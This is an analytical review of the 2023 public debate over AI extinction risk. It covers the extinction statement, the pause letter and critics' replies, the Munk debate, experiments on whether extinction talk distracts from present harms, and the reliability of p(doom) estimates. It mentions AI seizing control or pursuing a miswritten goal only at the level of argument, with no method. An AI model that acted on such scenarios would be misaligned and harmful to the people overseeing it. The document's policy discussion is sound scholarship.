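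The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* explains why it is so brief. People found it hard to voice concern about the worst dangers, and the Center thought a short statement might make it easier. It would also create "common knowledge", so that each worried researcher would know how many others were worried. Brevity had practical advantages too. The statement had only one line to disagree with, whereas Vardi could disagree with almost every line of the March letter. Because it recommends no policy, Hinton, who thought a pause unworkable, could sign it alongside people who wanted one. Journalists could also print it in full, as Meyer (2023) did in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

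The extinction statement is vague. It gives no probability, date or mechanism, and "a global priority" could mean a research programme or a worldwide ban.

The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war partly made up for this. It showed readers how seriously to take the danger without committing anyone to a number, and it suggested that governments could do something about it. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), director Dan Hendrycks said that countries had successfully cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. He also said that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to prepare for AI.

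But the comparison can easily suggest more than the signatories agreed to. They agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a claim about size or likelihood. The evidence for the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war is also of a different kind, because pandemics have killed millions of people and two cities have suffered nuclear attack.

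In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism* (2023), ITIF, a think tank friendly to the technology industry, objected to the extinction statement's choice of pandemics and nuclear war as examples. Pandemics start suddenly and bombs can go off at any time, whereas ITIF expected the risks of AI to build gradually. It thought climate change was a much better comparison, since fossil fuels are also widely used and bring great benefits as well as harm. The strength of this objection depends on the kind of catastrophe. A machine seizing control in a single decisive event would resemble a sudden attack, while the slow accumulation of harms that Kasirzadeh describes looks more like climate change, though Kasirzadeh still signed the statement.

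### The replies from the field

The mildest reply to the March letter came from 19 past, present and incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field. Their letter, published on the AAAI website in April 2023, offered what they called "a balanced perspective". It listed benefits such as cancer screening, protein structures and weather prediction, and problems including errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for criminals and effects on jobs. The presidents wanted governments to fund research on large models and regulate applications "insightfully", and companies to give university researchers access to their models.

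The presidents mentioned neither extinction nor a pause, but they encouraged work on AI's longer-term effects, and one of them, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, signed the extinction statement in May. The omission therefore doesn't show that they ruled out a catastrophe. The letter is better evidence of what senior researchers wanted to discuss in public than of how likely they thought a catastrophe was.

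Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun rejected the pause outright and argued against it in an online discussion that April. Ng (2023) also set out the case in *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*. Ng thought the letter's claims about AI's potential for harm were sensational and unrealistic. Ng argued that companies would not all stop voluntarily, and that if governments forced them to, the damage to competition and innovation would be worse. Ng also expected AGI to take decades, so a six-month pause would make little difference. Ng accepted that bias, job losses and concentrated power were real problems, but thought talk of runaway AI distracted people from them. Though a leading AI optimist, Ng agreed with Bender, one of the industry's fiercest critics, that the pause proposal added to AI hype, and thanked Bender for a line-by-line analysis of it. Ng rejected the May statement too, seeing no "meaningful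 risk" of extinction, according to Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no ‘meaningful risk’*.

LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the pause "a new wave of obscurantism" in the discussion, VentureBeat reported. He favoured regulating products but saw no point in regulating research, since research is how people learn to make systems safer. He also expected future systems to have a different, more controllable design. In June he told journalists in Paris that the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity was "preposterously ridiculous", as Fortune (2023) reported. He had no doubt that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he expected that people would be able to switch them off and that developers would not build a design they found unsafe.

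That last remark comes close to the real disagreement. LeCun assumed that developers would notice the danger and be free to act on it, whereas the signatories of the March letter described companies "locked in an out-of-control race", in which a firm that stops for safety loses to one that doesn't. Ng's practical objections to the pause don't depend on who is right about that, and they could be right even if extinction were quite likely. Hinton had similar practical doubts about the pause, though he took the risk of extinction seriously.

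### The Munk Debate

Bengio and LeCun debated each other in Toronto on 22 June 2023. Bengio and Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, defended the resolution that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell opposed it.

The organisers poll the audience before and after each debate, and the side that gains support wins. In this debate, the share who agreed that AI is an existential threat fell from 67% to 64%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) therefore lists a three-point win for LeCun and Mitchell, although most voters still disagreed with them.

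Even the three-point swing is doubtful. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers asked for votes by email instead. The number of replies is unknown, and the first published figures showed a larger swing, to 61% against 39%. Before the debate, 92% had said they might change their minds, but few seem to have done so. The voters were people who go to public debates, so their votes are not evidence of what the profession thinks.

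The arguments are more informative than the vote. According to von Wendt, who openly sides with Bengio and Tegmark, the two sceptics reached the same answer for different reasons. LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming but that people would make it docile, and he rated the danger about as low as that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time. If she was wrong about that, the sceptics' case would depend entirely on LeCun's belief that people would make superhuman AI docile.

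Tegmark put the risk above 10%. Within days of the debate, von Wendt had credited Bengio with a risk estimate of 10% to 50%, which Bengio corrected in the comments. That range was for the arrival of superhuman AI, and it came from a show of hands among reinforcement learning researchers at a workshop. The debate's resolution did not specify a probability, so someone who put the odds at 2% and someone who put them at 60% could both have voted for it.

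### Does extinction talk serve the companies?

The May statement on extinction invited suspicion because some of its signers were selling AI. Goudarzi (2023) asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* why they kept releasing technology they feared.

Some critics answered that fear of AI helps to advertise it. The columnist Brian Merchant argued, in a passage that the Los Angeles Times quoted, that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman, because a program powerful enough to end the world would seem able to write a company's emails. Ng had already called doom talk another form of hype, because it leads people to overestimate what AI can do. LeCun was still making similar complaints three years later, about predictions of mass unemployment, and *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* (Angelo, 2026) reported his attack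 on company heads who make them.

Other critics suspected a plan to shape the law. The technology writer Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center for AI Safety's funding was opaque and speculated that its campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. The Los Angeles Times compared this to Facebook, which had asked for regulation and then got a say when legislators wrote the rules. If a law required every developer of a large model to hold a licence costing $10 million, OpenAI could easily pay, but a start-up or a university probably couldn't.

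Either version explains the alarm only if companies gain from talking about extinction, they talk about it for that reason, and people with nothing to gain play little or no part in raising the alarm.

Companies plausibly gain from talk of extinction, but the critics did not show that they do. Such talk may impress investors, but it may also frighten customers and attract regulators. Merchant's argument works best for a vague, future danger, which makes the product seem powerful and requires no change to it today. The May statement warned of such a danger. However, it proposed no rules, so the claim that it was meant to shut out rivals has to rest on what executives asked for elsewhere.

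The March letter fits the theory badly. A pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have hurt OpenAI most, and the leading companies' executives didn't sign. If anyone stood to profit, it was their competitors. Mostaque and Leahy ran AI companies, and soon after the letter appeared, the press reported that Musk was backing a rival chatbot called "TruthGPT". So a critic can find a commercial motive for a pause as well as for regulation, which makes the theory hard to test.

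Motives are even harder to establish. Hassabis asked for an AI ethics board years before there were chatbots to promote, which suggests that his concern, at least, was sincere. Sincere people can also have commercial reasons for their public statements. The companies' response to proposed binding legislation would be better evidence than anything they signed in 2023, because opposing it would be hard to reconcile with the statement.

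The objection is weakest for signatories outside the companies. Of the first 50 signatories listed on the Center for AI Safety's statement, 28 gave a post at a university, public body or non-profit, and 22 gave one at a company (counting Bill Gates, who is listed under his private office). The 28 include Martin Hellman, a pioneer of cryptography, and the climate scientist Alan Robock, neither of whom obviously profits if people overrate chatbots. Hinton had quit his job at Google. A university post doesn't rule out shares or consulting fees, and safety researchers may receive more grants when people are frightened. But these interests are much smaller than Altman's, and they can't explain why Bengio would cast doubt on the value of his life's work.

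The sceptics had interests too. LeCun worked for Meta, whose leaders did not sign the May statement, and he argued for open-source AI, which strict licensing could make difficult. Ng ran AI businesses. The AAAI presidents, most of whom listed university posts, asked for public research money and access to corporate models. Dismissing arguments because of financial interests would exclude nearly everyone in this debate. Such interests are a good reason to give less weight to an executive's word, but they don't show whether the danger is real.

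### What a signature shows

The two texts showed that worry about extinction had spread well beyond philosophy departments. The Center for AI Safety verified the signatories of its statement by email or personal contact, and they included people who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. After May 2023, nobody could reasonably claim that everyone who understood the technology thought the idea was absurd.

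The signatures don't show how common the worry was, because the organisers reported how many people signed but not how many they asked or how many refused. The Future of Life Institute approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures directly in the weeks before it published the March letter, then opened it to the public, so many of the 31,810 signatories may never have worked on AI. The 350 or so signatories of the May statement have more professional standing, but they are a small part of a field whose researchers presented more than 100,000 papers at the twelve conferences Roytburg and Miller studied.

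The signatures also don't show how strongly people agreed, or with what. Barto signed both texts, but the points he made to Struckman and Kupiec were fairly modest. He said that an AI system will optimise the goal its designer wrote down, which may not be what the designer wanted, and that civil engineers don't test a new kind of bridge by letting the public drive over it. Koppel, who also signed the March letter, thought that anything more powerful than GPT-4 was unsafe to build at all.

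A missing signature is even harder to interpret. Hinton opposed the March letter because of China, Ng opposed it because the danger seemed remote, and most other researchers who didn't sign were never asked why. Those who disagreed also organised, and many people signed an optimistic letter that the British Computer Society circulated that summer.

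## The claim that extinction talk distracts from present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism of the March 2023 pause letter came from researchers whose work it cited. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell wrote "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that compares language models to parrots because the models string words together by probability, without reference to their meaning. They argued that the letter turned attention towards machines that did not exist and away from people whom AI companies were already harming. (Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, is not the Melanie Mitchell who spoke at the Munk Debate.)

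### How the critics put it

Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people tell real media from synthetic. But they thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They listed three current harms that they said the letter left out: companies exploiting workers and taking other people's data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. This was a little unfair, since the signatories did ask about propaganda and lost jobs. But they asked about these as things machines might do, and Gebru and colleagues were concerned with the current conduct of companies.

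Gebru and colleagues were also concerned that people who think of a chatbot as a powerful digital mind trust it too readily and blame it for its builders' decisions. They wanted laws that would force companies to label synthetic media, document their training data and model designs, and answer for what their products produce. They wanted a say for the people most affected, including gig workers, artists and the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering chatbots' output. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

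In June 2023, the journal *Nature* made this argument in an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which *Big bang, low bar* quotes. The editors concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Their examples of real harm included biased decisions, lost jobs and autocratic governments' misuse of facial recognition, according to Semafor's *Researchers think there's a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*.

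Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, find two arguments in the editorial. The first is that talk of doom encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The second is that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The first argument goes beyond distraction, because a race would make AI more dangerous.

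People with very different interests have made the same complaint. Swoboda and colleagues quote Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, who said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was building large models itself, and a company in that position might welcome a debate that didn't address limits on such models.

### Attention, money, talent and law

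The word "distraction" covers at least four claims:

- People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs.
- Funders pay for research on extinction with money that would otherwise have gone to research on present harms.
- Talented researchers choose to work on future dangers when they might have worked on current ones.
- Legislators and regulators spend time on hypothetical disasters and neglect the harms in front of them.

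Roytburg and Miller describe a version of the argument that covers money, talent and attention, though they don't try to judge whether it is true. They call the result "deferred justice", because fairness is put off until the speculative risks have been dealt with. Four AI researchers set out the usual reasoning in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which is that people and institutions have limited attention. That is true, but the attention given to extinction need not be taken from other AI problems. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction might drop one about house prices, and people who read the extinction story might then want to know what else is wrong with AI.

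Even if extinction talk were shown to draw money or attention away from present harms, that would be a mistake only if extinction were unlikely or nobody could do anything useful about it. Gebru and colleagues don't take the danger seriously, since they call the digital minds "imaginary". Their argument about priorities therefore depends on their judgement that extinction is unlikely, and a reader who doesn't share that judgement has little reason to accept the argument.

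### The Zurich experiments

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 participants through the survey platform Prolific, balanced for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part more than once. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain. Study 3, in June, had 4,800 in the United States.

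Each study had four groups. One read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second read five about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

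Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated "capability", meaning how likely AI was to cause an outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately about likelihood within ten years and impact if the outcome occurred. They used all three measures in Study 3.

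The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 points in Study 3. The rise on a ten-point scale in Study 3 was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance. The table gives the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests.

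| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

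Only one of the seven estimates points towards distraction. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a result that just missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. Study 3, which was larger, found a slight rise. Its margin of error is about 0.3 points either way, so its result is hard to reconcile with a drop of more than 0.2 points. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about present harms, while those in Study 3 rated them all. The drop in Study 2 may have been due to chance or to these differences.

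In Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact.

These results are good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or misinformation. They are weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, because participants saw five headlines once, and the headlines moved their fear of extinction by only about a quarter of a point. A rating scale also lets people give everything a high score. Someone can still think biased lending is serious but hear less about it because newspapers are covering something else.

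The article's title is broader than what Hoes and Gilardi tested. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said only that talk of distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The participants were members of the public, so their answers can't show how a foundation divides its grants, how a graduate chooses a thesis or how a parliament sets its agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to chatbots, also treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves the questions about institutions open.

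### Money, jobs and legislation

There is little evidence on whether extinction talk diverts money from present harms, and it is mostly indirect. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they see no evidence that fear of extinction caused the rise. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Most of this money was also for building products, while the critics' complaint is about research and advocacy.

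Funders continued to support work on present harms after the extinction statement of May 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Its 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. Two years later, the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a five-year programme, funded by ten foundations, covering the arts, work, democracy, education and security. These grants rule out a collapse in funding, but they can't show whether present harms would have received even more without the talk of extinction. Foundations with a long interest in work and democracy may never have considered paying for extinction research.

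There is even less evidence on whether safety draws talent away from ethics. A proper test would follow students and researchers over time and record who moved from ethics to safety, and why. Roytburg and Miller's study of conference papers comes closest, but they counted publications rather than tracking careers. They found 2,874 papers purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 that mixed the two between 2020 and 2025, so ethics research was clearly not disappearing. However, two of the three specialist conferences in their collection are about ethics and one is about safety, which probably inflates the ethics count. Companies also hire many safety researchers, whose work may never reach a conference.

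Both sides cite examples when they argue about regulation. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in Scientific American in 2023 that companies' research reports steered regulators towards imaginary scenarios. They cited the voluntary commitments that AI executives had made to President Biden that summer, which they called "toothless".

Swoboda and colleagues reply that politicians kept working on present harms. Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, but anyone can check these examples. The examples show that present harms stayed on the agenda, but not how much time politicians gave them. Comparing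 hours of hearings, or the number of officials working on each subject, before and after spring 2023 would give better evidence.

The critics have a stronger case in Europe, because the EU Code of Practice does not include discrimination among the risks that developers must assess, although the AI Act deals with biased hiring and lending tools elsewhere. Some legislators agree with the critics. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, but it did not rule out a catastrophe.

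Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, but accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a regulator worried about bias might make companies clean their training data, which someone worried about an AI takeover might think useless.

### Can the two concerns support each other?

Some researchers think much of the work on AI's present harms would also reduce the risk of extinction. In August 2023, Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The Noema essayists, who consider the existential risk an illusion, also thought that focusing on present concerns would reduce longer-term dangers. The disclosure rules that Gebru and colleagues want are a plausible example. A regulator who can demand the details of a model's training to check it for bias could use the same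 power to check it for dangerous abilities.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, make the most detailed case that safety research already addresses present-day problems. They searched two academic databases in November 2023, followed citations from 11 influential papers, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383 papers. They sorted the papers by type of risk. The largest group dealt with "noise and outliers", such as a classifier that fails on blurred images or wrongly labelled data. The smallest of the eight groups, "undesirable behaviour", included the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

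They conclude that AI safety belongs with older kinds of safety engineering, such as the work that keeps aircraft and medicines safe. They think presenting it as a project to prevent extinction can drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and turn people who doubt the extinction story against safety measures in general. They share some of the critics' worries about extinction talk but still want research on existential risk to continue. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a related philosophical argument against drawing a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms.

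The method favours their conclusion. They searched for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and a search for "robust" will find much routine engineering. They also left out online forums and most papers that had not been peer reviewed, where, as they acknowledge, much of the writing about existential risk appears. Making a classifier cope with blurred images also does not help underpaid data workers. The review shows that safety research is broader than its reputation suggests, but most of that broader work is engineering that does not address the harms Gebru and colleagues listed.

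Ethics researchers had already objected to the idea that the two groups belong together. In a July 2023 post that OODA Loop republished in part, Bender rejected talk of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical. The word implies that the two were once one group. Bender contrasted people frightened by "fantasies of all-powerful 'AIs'" with people documenting actual harm, and on that view the two were never united. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh cite the post as a sign of a "divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere", but they don't answer its historical point.

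Their next study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), suggests that cooperation between AI ethics and AI safety is rare. They used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and checked 272 of its decisions by hand. About 95% of the papers did not seriously engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 mentioned both sets of concerns without really connecting them, 59 tried to combine them, and 32 attacked the other side. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack the other side, but only 1.5% of them did. Some argued that people who fear losing control of AI credit it with abilities that deployed systems often lack.

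Many of the 59 papers that combined the fields were about whose values an AI system should follow. Ethics researchers also criticise safety research on this question, because they doubt that a developer can reduce people's conflicting values to one target. The 59 papers were not about the engineering problems that the earlier review had emphasised. None dealt with making models robust, a subject that a fifth of the unengaged papers covered.

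Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that the two communities perhaps should not merge, since separate groups can pursue ideas that a compromise would weaken. They suspect that funding and lobbying may explain much of the hostility, but they did not study either. Kasirzadeh now also works at Google DeepMind. Hostile criticism has also been of some use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that safety researchers responded by taking up wider subjects, including governance and the safety of whole systems.

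## Data scientists and computing professionals: the 2023 counter-letter and the statistical objection

Data scientists and engineers who apply AI outside the frontier companies have rarely taken a collective public position on extinction. The closest they have come is a three-sentence British letter from July 2023, though its signatories came from across the computing profession.

### The British Computer Society letter

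On 7 June 2023, eight days after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the professional body BCS (formerly the British Computer Society) invited signatures for a letter on AI. The letter says that "AI is not an existential threat to humanity" and that it will be a force for good if people make the right decisions about it (BCS, 2023). The rest describes how the UK could help set professional and technical standards for AI jobs, supported by a code of conduct, international cooperation and properly funded regulation, so that "Coded in Britain" becomes a mark of ethical, high-quality AI.

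More than 1,370 people, including company founders, chief executives and academics, had signed the letter when BCS published it on 18 July (Fortune, 2023). BCS's *The future of AI* lists some of them, including Michael Mainelli, chairman of the Z/Yen Group, and Max Bramer, an emeritus professor of information technology who chaired BCS's specialist group on AI. The letter drew about four times as many signatures as the May statement on extinction, but most of BCS's tens of thousands of members did not sign it.

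Rashik Parmar, the chief executive of BCS, said the letter showed that the British technology community didn't believe in a "nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords", according to the BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good*. That scenario is easy to dismiss, but the May statement named no scenario, and the slow collapses that Kasirzadeh and others describe don't require robots.

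It is also unclear how many signatories meant to reject the risk of extinction. BCS's *Sign our open letter on the future of AI* told people that by adding their names they agreed that the UK could help lead on international standards for responsible AI. It did not say that they were also rejecting the risk of extinction, although the letter's first words do reject it. Someone who cared mainly about professional standards could have signed without thinking hard about the opening clause. The letter's opening sentence rules out an existential threat unconditionally but promises benefits only if people make good decisions, and it gives no reason why bad decisions could not lead to a catastrophe.

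BCS was less relaxed about policy than its opening line suggests. According to AI Magazine's *Chartered Institute for IT declare AI as a “force for good”*, it wanted regulators to govern the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and to give companies "sandboxes", safe areas for testing. It opposed a halt because it thought one would fail and help bad actors get ahead. Hinton had made a similar objection to the pause proposed in March.

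### Jeremy Howard on concentrated power

The data scientist Jeremy Howard made a much fuller argument the same month. He co-founded fast.ai, which teaches programmers without a research background to build AI models. Howard had already replied to such warnings on 30 May, the day the extinction statement appeared, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023). He wrote it with the philosopher Seth Lazar and Arvind Narayanan, and they argued that the greatest risks from a technology have usually come from the people who control it.

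In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard applied this idea to proposals for licensing the developers of the most capable models. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI might become extremely powerful. He argued that nobody can guarantee that people will do no harm with a general-purpose model, just as nobody can guarantee it for a pen or a computer. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the model itself out of the public's hands and let people use it only through a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Staff at the companies running these services would still have full access, which would give them an enormous advantage over everyone else. Other groups would want the same advantage, and the richest would train their own models while the least scrupulous would steal one. Howard concluded that a handful of organisations could end up more powerful than any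 state.

Howard feared that this would undo the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and political power spread to more people. He wanted governments to support open-source models, consult widely and be humble about what they could predict.

Ng's case against the pause weakens if AGI turns out to be close, but Howard's argument about licensing gets stronger, because unequal access matters more when the technology is more powerful. Someone could put p(doom) at 30% and still agree with Howard. Many specialists in existential risk share part of his worry. Most respondents to the February 2026 summit survey wanted more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power.

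The argument depends on whether defenders benefit from open models as much as attackers do. In cybersecurity they might, because a company with the same model as a criminal can look for security flaws first and repair them. Defense is harder in biology, because one person with an engineered virus could start an outbreak in a day, while a vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. Open models also don't spread power evenly, since few people can afford the computers needed to run the largest ones.

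The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in 2026 Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and that on 12 June the U.S. government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A data scientist's access to the best tools could now depend on nationality. This is close to the inequality Howard predicted, although it came from export controls rather than developer licensing. These restrictions don't show that releasing the same models openly would have been safer.

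### What developer surveys ask

A letter and an essay cannot show what ordinary data scientists think. Large surveys of software developers reach far more people, but they focus on tools and working life. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 30,903 responses from 169 countries for its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026). Its 103 questions included how people use AI, where they learn new skills and how happy they are at work. The previous year's survey asked whether respondents saw AI as a threat to their current job, which is a different question from whether it threatens humanity.

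Other surveys have a similar focus. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), from a research programme on software teams, covers how many AI models people use at work and how much they have customised them. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 24,534 developers between April and June 2025. In JetBrains' *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers' fears about AI in coding "center on losing control", alongside worries about code quality, security and their own competence. People use similar language in the debate about catastrophe, but developers with these fears may never have thought about AI causing one.

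Our World in Data warns that Stack Overflow's survey is more likely to reach the site's frequent users, so the results may not represent developers worldwide. JetBrains' *State of Developer Ecosystem Report* (2025) acknowledges a similar bias towards JetBrains customers. Data scientists are only a small part of these samples.

Working data scientists' views on catastrophe are therefore poorly measured. Claims that people outside the AI companies dismiss the danger, or that they share the fear, rest on letters, essays and anecdotes. A better survey would pick data scientists at random from employers' records and ask them how likely a clearly defined event is to happen by a fixed date.

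### Why nobody can check a p(doom)

Part of a data scientist's job is judging whether a probability can be trusted, and one of the strongest criticisms of p(doom) is statistical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", argue that governments should not base policy on such estimates. In the subtitle, they write that speculation "gets laundered through pseudo-quantification", meaning that a guess looks like a measurement once somebody attaches a percentage to it.

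An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of a crash because it has records of many similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. AI has never caused human extinction, and people disagree about which past events are similar enough to count. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which comparison is chosen. It is high if based on species that met a more intelligent competitor, and near zero if based on earlier inventions that people expected to end the world.

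A good theory can make up for missing records. No asteroid has wiped out humanity either, but astronomers can estimate the risk by counting the large ones, calculating their orbits and working out the energy of an impact from well-tested physics. AI researchers have no tested model that converts a system's abilities and the precautions around it into a probability of extinction, so they have to rely on personal judgement.

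People do trust some personal judgements, such as those of a weather forecaster with a record of rain on about 10% of the days given a 10% chance. Forecasts of extinction have no such record. Suppose Ana gives a catastrophe this century a 1% chance, Ben gives it 10%, and the century ends without one. Ana had assigned that outcome a probability of 0.99 and Ben 0.90, so the evidence favours Ana by a factor of 0.99/0.90 = 1.1. An observer who began by thinking the two equally credible would now give Ana's figure a 52% chance of being the better one, almost no change after a hundred years.

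The observer would need 32 independent and comparable periods without a catastrophe to favour Ana by 20 to 1, since 1.1³¹ is about 19.2 and 1.1³² is about 21.1. If each forecast covers a century, that would take 3,200 years. A single catastrophe would favour Ben by 10 to 1, but if it were extinction, nobody would be left to update their beliefs.

Skill on ordinary questions does not solve this. The standard Brier score squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true chance of a rare event is 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% will on average score only about 0.00008 worse than one who says 0.1% (the difference is (0.01 − 0.001)²), so a forecaster could exaggerate every rare danger tenfold and still have an excellent record.

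The objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 10% applies equally to very low estimates, such as 0.01%. The BCS letter's flat denial of an existential threat is no easier to test.

### When a decision needs a number

Supporters of forecasting reply that governments have to decide anyway, and that every decision implies some view of the odds. In a comment on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus, a doctoral researcher on AI risk suggested starting from the decision and asking what probability would change it.

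Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and a safety-testing rule that costs 1 unit would halve its probability. The rule is worthwhile if the probability is above 0.2%, because halving a 0.2% chance of losing 1,000 units saves 1 unit on average. Ana and Ben should both support it, even without settling their dispute. If a long worldwide pause would also halve the probability but would cost 20 units, the threshold rises to 4%, so Ben should support the pause and Ana should oppose it. A government that rejects the testing rule is acting as though the probability were below 0.2%, even if it refuses to name a figure.

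Narayanan and Kapoor's advice fits the first half of this example quite well. They favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates, including the possibility that the risk is negligible. They object to burdensome restrictions that only a high estimate would justify, because a government owes the public reasons that people can examine. This is a good argument against treating somebody's 10% as a fact, but a weaker one against restrictions in general, because the case for doing without them also depends on an estimate. They suggest that restrictive policies are likely to increase existential risk, a claim that needs evidence as much as a p(doom) does.

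Numerical estimates also make disagreements easier to find. Two people may both call AI "a serious risk" when one means 0.5% and the other means 50%. Estimates can be useful for this even if they are too unreliable for a cost–benefit calculation.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict the future, tried to get better estimates by having people with opposing views argue. It ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants included specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease, as well as "superforecasters", who have an unusually accurate record on short-term questions. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster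 put it at 1%.

The gap was wider on AI. Thirty AI specialists gave a median probability of 12% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Eighty-eight superforecasters gave 2.13%. For extinction caused by AI, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. The two groups' forecasts did not converge, despite months of argument and rewards for persuasive reasoning. By the same arithmetic as for Ana and Ben, an observer would need 113 comparable centuries without an extinction to favour the superforecasters' extinction figure over the specialists' by 20 to 1.

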